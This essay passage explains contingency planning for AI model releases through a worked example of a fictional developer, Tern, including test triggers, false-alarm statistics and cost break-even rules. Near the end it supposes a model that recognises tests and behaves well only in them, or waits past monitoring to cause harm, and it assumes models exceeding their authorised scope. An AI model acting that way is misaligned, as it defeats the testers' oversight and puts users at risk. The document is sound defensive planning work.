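The views of Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment, give the objection a more practical basis. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in December 2025, he said he expected developers to see problems coming, and that they could already work on the underlying challenges, such as overseeing systems more capable than people. If he is right, a developer loses little by leaving the details until a problem is close. He does see some risk that lessons from weaker AIs will not apply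 to AIs powerful enough to take over.

But Shah also thinks the bigger challenge is getting safety work done amid an AI company's competing demands, rather than knowing what work to do. That is a reason for a branch to include detail about how the work will get done. The U.S. Army's *Planning*, an article on preventable errors, describes a battalion that finished its planning without an order of march (the sequence in which its units would move). It reports that staffs usually plan the manoeuvre well but do not always plan the other functions as thoroughly. A developer could likewise design excellent tests but fail to plan who will warn customers.

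The order of march is a fact about the battalion, so the staff could write it down without predicting what the enemy would do. Much of the detail in a branch is like this. A company can ask its own employees how long it takes to move customers from one model to another, who can approve a delay, and how many spare servers it will have next month.

### A branch written out

Writing a branch is the easiest way to see how much its writer has to invent. Suppose a developer called Tern plans to release a new model on 30 October. Its staff assume that the model will exceed its authorised scope (for instance, by opening files it was told to leave alone) no more often than the last model, which did so in 2 per cent of test runs. Tern and the figures in this example are illustrative.

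| Part of the branch | Tern's entry |
|---|---|
| Base plan | Release the new model to all customers on 30 October |
| Planning assumption | The new model exceeds its scope in no more than 2% of test runs |
| Indicator | Number of violations in 400 test runs, starting on 29 September |
| Trigger | 15 or more violations, or fewer than 400 finished runs by 9 October |
| Decision point | When the fifteenth violation appears, and no later than 9 October |
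| Decider | Anna Whitlock, head of model safety, or her deputy if she does not answer within two hours; neither has a bonus tied to the release |
| Action | Hold the release, reroute customers to the last model and start repairs |
| Reserved resources | An option on servers to run the last model until 31 December, six engineers for repairs, and computing for two more rounds of tests |
| Restart condition | 10 or fewer violations in 400 runs of new tests, with at most two attempts |
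| Sequel if the trigger is not met | Release on 30 October, keep the last model ready for 30 days and count violations in real use |
| Sequel if the repair works | Release on 30 November at the earliest |
| Sequel if the last attempt gives 11 to 14 violations | Release a version that cannot use outside tools, and keep working on the full one |
| Sequel if the last attempt gives 15 or more | Cancel the model, keep the last one on sale and add the failed tests to those for the next model |

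The layout follows NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), which suggests that staffs link each decision point to the earliest and latest times to decide and to the information the commander will need. Its one-page example covers when to move to an alternative supply base. The warning sign is a threat of ground attack that has disrupted the main base for more than two weeks. The commander must also know facts about his own side, such as whether the other base is ready, whether the host country can guard it, and whether he has the authority to order the move.

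Tern's staff should also check before 29 September whether Whitlock can hold a release without the chief executive's signature, because if not, the branch names the wrong person.

Most entries in Tern's branch are dates, people and resources, and almost none are forecasts. The main exception is the trigger, which looks the most like false precision.

### Why 15 violations

If the true rate is still 2 per cent, Tern should expect eight violations in 400 runs, but chance will produce more or fewer. Assuming that the runs are independent of one another, the chance of exactly k violations when the true rate is p is

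C(400, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(400 − k),

where C(400, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 400 runs go wrong. To find the chance of a false alarm, Tern's staff set p at 0.02, add up the results for k from 0 to 14, and subtract the total from 1. The answer is 1.6 per cent. With p at 0.05, the same sum gives the chance of catching a model whose rate has risen to 5 per cent, which is 90.1 per cent.

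The table gives the same calculation for other rates and for two more sensitive triggers.

| True rate of violations | Expected number in 400 runs | Chance of 15 or more | Chance of 12 or more | Chance of 9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | 1.6% | 11.0% | 40.7% |
| 3% | 12 | 22.5% | 54.0% | 84.9% |
| 4% | 16 | 63.6% | 87.8% | 98.0% |
| 5% | 20 | 90.1% | 98.1% | 99.8% |

If Tern held the release whenever the new model did worse than the last one, which means nine or more violations, it would halt an ordinary model about four times in ten, and Whitlock's colleagues would soon learn to ignore her. A trigger of 15 avoids this, but it usually misses a rise to 3 per cent. Someone has to judge whether a rate 50 per cent higher than the last model's is tolerable, because that can't be calculated. If the violations could do serious harm, 12 would be a better choice.

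A smaller test would be much less accurate. With 100 runs and a trigger of four, the false alarm rate is 14 per cent and the chance of catching a model with a true rate of 5 per cent falls to 74 per cent.

Fifteen violations is the point at which Whitlock must stop and decide. She may hold the release at 14, or go ahead at 15 if she can justify it. A critic could still say that the number misleads people into thinking 14 is safe, but Whitlock would be foolish to treat 14 violations, a rate of 3.5 per cent, as a clean result.

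The figures are less exact than they look, though Tern can partly fix this. The old model's 2 per cent is itself an estimate. If it came from eight violations in 400 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 4 per cent, so Tern should run the old model through the new tests as well. The runs may also not be independent. If Tern repeats each of 40 tasks ten times, and the model always does the same thing on the same task, Tern really has only 40 runs. Two bad tasks are then enough to set off the trigger, and the false alarm rate rises to 19 per cent. Using 400 different tasks would avoid this.

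The restart condition is stricter than the original test because repeated attempts give a bad model more chances to pass. If Tern could repeat the test until it got fewer than 15 violations, a model with a 5 per cent violation rate would pass within three attempts about 27 per cent of the time. With a limit of ten violations and two attempts, the same model would pass less than 2 per cent of the time, while a model repaired to a 2 per cent rate would pass about 97 per cent of the time.

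### Working back from the release date

Tern's customers have already arranged to switch on 30 October. Rerouting them to the previous model takes 21 days, so the latest date for the decision is 9 October. The tests take ten days at 40 runs a day, so they have to start by 29 September.

Tern has 31 days between the start of testing and the release. It spends ten finding out whether it has a problem and leaves 21 for the people who would have to deal with it. NATO suggests a similar division for headquarters that plan one after another. Each should use no more than a third of the available time to decide, so that those below it have time to prepare.

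Tern's timetable has no slack, and a two-day fault in the test computers would push testing past the decision point. The branch allows for this by treating unfinished tests as a trigger, so that nobody gains by testing slowly. Starting a few days earlier would be an easy improvement. A bad result might also come early, because Tern can act as soon as it sees the fifteenth violation. At a 5 per cent violation rate, that would take about 300 runs on average, which Tern would reach around 6 October.

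If Tern holds the release on 9 October and spends three weeks on repairs, it can begin the second round of tests on 30 October and finish on 9 November. Moving the customers to the repaired model takes another 21 days, so the move can finish on 30 November at the earliest.

### When a branch is worth preparing

Preparing the branch costs Tern $0.5 million. Each day of delay to the release costs $2 million, and Tern's staff think that without a branch they would need 14 more days to sort out a failure. The branch would therefore save $28 million if Tern needed it. It pays for itself if

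chance of needing it × $28 million > $0.5 million,

which is true when the chance is above 0.5 ÷ 28, or about 1.8 per cent.

This break-even rule is the best reply to the false precision objection, because Tern only has to judge whether the chance of the failure is above 1.8 per cent, or roughly one release in 56. Managers who put the chance at 5, 15 and 40 per cent would all prepare the branch. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, and its faults resembled the ones Tern is worried about, so it would be hard for anyone at Tern to argue that the chance is less than one in 56.

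Tern's estimates of costs and savings could be wrong as well. If preparation costs three times as much as Tern expects and saves only half as many days, the break-even chance rises to about 11 per cent. The manager who said 5 per cent should then change her mind, but the one who said 40 per cent need not. Tern should therefore look for better estimates only if they could change its decision.

The simple rule leaves out false alarms. If an ordinary model sets off the trigger, Tern can go straight to a second test without repairs, but the release still slips by ten days, which costs $20 million. A 1.6 per cent chance of a false alarm therefore adds about $0.3 million to the expected cost of having the branch. Allowing for this, and for the one bad model in ten that the test misses, the break-even chance is about 3 per cent.

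False alarms also affect how Whitlock should read the result. If there was a 10 per cent chance beforehand that the rate had risen to 5 per cent, and otherwise it was still 2 per cent, a triggered alarm is correct about 86 per cent of the time. If the chance beforehand was only 2 per cent, the alarm is correct barely more than half the time. So the less Tern expected a problem, the more sensible it is to order the second test before the engineers change anything.

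### Where the arithmetic fails

The rule works because Tern's losses are in dollars. If the possible loss is a very large number of deaths, any price for it is arbitrary, and the break-even chance falls almost to zero. If planners priced the loss at $1 trillion, the rule would justify spending $0.5 million on a branch with a one-in-two-million chance of being used. They would then have to prepare for nearly every disaster they could describe, and the rule would no longer help them choose. They would do better to set a budget for the worst dangers and spend it on the preparations that seem to reduce them most, or to take the decision to someone outside the company.

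Even with smaller losses, the $2 million a day counts only Tern's own money. If the model would mostly harm people who are not Tern's customers, this calculation will justify too little preparation. A regulator making the same calculation would use a different figure.

Some triggers cannot be measured. The Allied planners of 1943 never settled what would count as a collapse of German morale, and Anthropic has had trouble defining when its models have automated its research. A company in that position can put the burden on a date instead. It might write that unless the safety team has signed a statement by 9 October that it can defend the release, the release is off. Nobody can measure whether a model is trustworthy, but anybody can see whether there is a signature. (A signature is only as good as the person signing, so the rule still relies on judgement.)

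A model that behaves differently under test is much harder to deal with. Suppose Tern's new model has a true violation rate of 5 per cent but recognises 70 per cent of the tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Tern will see violations in only 1.5 per cent of runs, or about six in 400. The chance of seeing at least 15 falls from 90 per cent to about one in 800. The model will also look safer than the last one, so Whitlock would release it with more confidence than usual.

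Changing the trigger can't fix this, because the evidence itself is wrong. This is why Tern's branch has a sequel even when the tests go well. For 30 days after the release, staff count violations in real use and keep the previous model ready. That helps if the violations are survivable and the model misbehaves within those 30 days. If the model can wait 31 days, or needs only one opportunity to do catastrophic harm, Tern would need protections that don't depend on catching the misbehavior.

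### Choosing which branches to write

Tern's release depends on other assumptions too, perhaps that the servers arrive on time, that no rival releases first, and that nobody steals the model. Ten assumptions that can each hold or fail give 1,024 combinations, and the base plan covers only the one in which they all hold. Preparing for the other 1,023 at $0.5 million each would cost more than $500 million, and nobody would have time to read all the plans.

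Most of those combinations are very unlikely. If each assumption has a 10 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that all ten hold is about 35 per cent, and the chance that exactly one fails is about 39 per cent. Ten branches, one for each single failure, therefore cover more of the probability than the base plan. Preparing for every pair of failures would take another 45 branches and cover about 19 per cent more. The remaining 968 combinations have a combined chance of about 7 per cent.

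Real failures are not independent. If a thief gets into Tern's network, the model may be stolen and the test results corrupted on the same day. Staff should therefore look for pairs of failures with a common cause and leave out the rest.

Armies also consider danger when deciding which branches to keep, so their staffs prepare for the enemy's most dangerous course of action as well as the most likely one. Tern would ignore theft of its model if it planned only by likelihood, and would be unprepared for routine server delays if it planned only by danger. It might reasonably write full branches for excessive scope violations, which are fairly likely, and for theft, which is less likely but much worse.

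Grouping failures by response shortens the list further. If a model exceeded its scope, gave dangerous answers or failed a legal review, Tern would hold the release and keep customers on the previous model. Each failure needs its own trigger, but all three can share the same servers, customer notices and approvals, which are the expensive part of the preparation.

Whoever decides which branches to cut may misjudge the dangers. The humanitarian planners who prepared for refugees and oil fires in Iraq had presumably also chosen the dangers that seemed most likely and most severe. Tern can reduce this risk a little by keeping one simple branch for events that fit none of the others. In that branch, a named person on duty stops the affected system, preserves the records and calls the people who can decide what to do next. This would be a poor response to almost any event, but better than having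 to discuss who should act.

### Near and distant events

The false precision objection is strongest against detailed plans for distant events. American joint doctrine allows for this with four levels of planning detail, from a commander's estimate of the options to a complete operation plan. The table applies these levels to events an AI developer might face, with illustrative dates.

| Level | Military product | Event for an AI developer | What the developer writes |
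|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An estimate comparing possible courses of action | AI that can replace the whole research staff, perhaps two years away | A page of options and the evidence that would help to choose between them |
| 2 | An outline of the chosen course, without annexes | A model due in nine months reaches a dangerous capability before its safeguards are ready | The main steps, how long each takes, and who is responsible |
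| 3 | A shortened plan, with annexes only where they are essential | A release due in three months fails its safety tests | A provisional trigger and decision date, with full detail for the slowest step |
| 4 | A complete plan with all annexes and a timetable for moving forces | Tern's release on 30 October, or a theft that could happen tonight | The full branch, with names, telephone numbers and a rehearsal |

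Tern plans for theft at the fourth level of detail, although nobody thinks a theft is imminent, because the level depends on how much warning the company would have. Tern can work out the details of a far-off release as the date approaches, but it would get no warning of a theft.

The second-level entry needs care because some lead times are longer than the time left before the event. If a safeguard takes a year to build and the model is due in nine months, the outline has come too late for the safeguard to be ready. Listing how long each step takes is enough to show this, and a more detailed guess about the model would not help.

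Large army staffs assign each planning horizon to a different team. According to From the Green Notebook's *How to Succeed in a World of Merciless Taskers* (2020), one team plans operations from 72 hours ahead to 60 or 90 days ahead, and hands each plan to the current operations staff when it is ready to be carried out. Another team works on anything further away. The article treats the exact periods as less important than having a team for each. Without a separate team for the long term, the people preparing a developer's next release would do all the planning. They would reasonably put off the page about two years from now until after 30 October, and by then they would be busy with the following release.

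A long, detailed scenario of the distant future can still be worth writing, as long as nobody uses it as a branch. Scott Alexander reports in *Introducing Plan A* that Daniel Kokotajlo sees their scenario as a floor for other proposals. When a politician proposes something else for AI, people can ask whether the politician has an idea of where it ends, and whether that ending is at least as good. The comparison needs detail, because a vague ending is hard to judge, but it doesn't matter much that the dates are wrong.

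A branch needs accurate dates, and Tern can only get them right for a short time. The branch's trigger, servers and six engineers are all specific to one release, and the branch expires 30 days after that release. The staff can reuse the layout and probably the test for the next model, but they will have to ask again how long it takes to move the customers.
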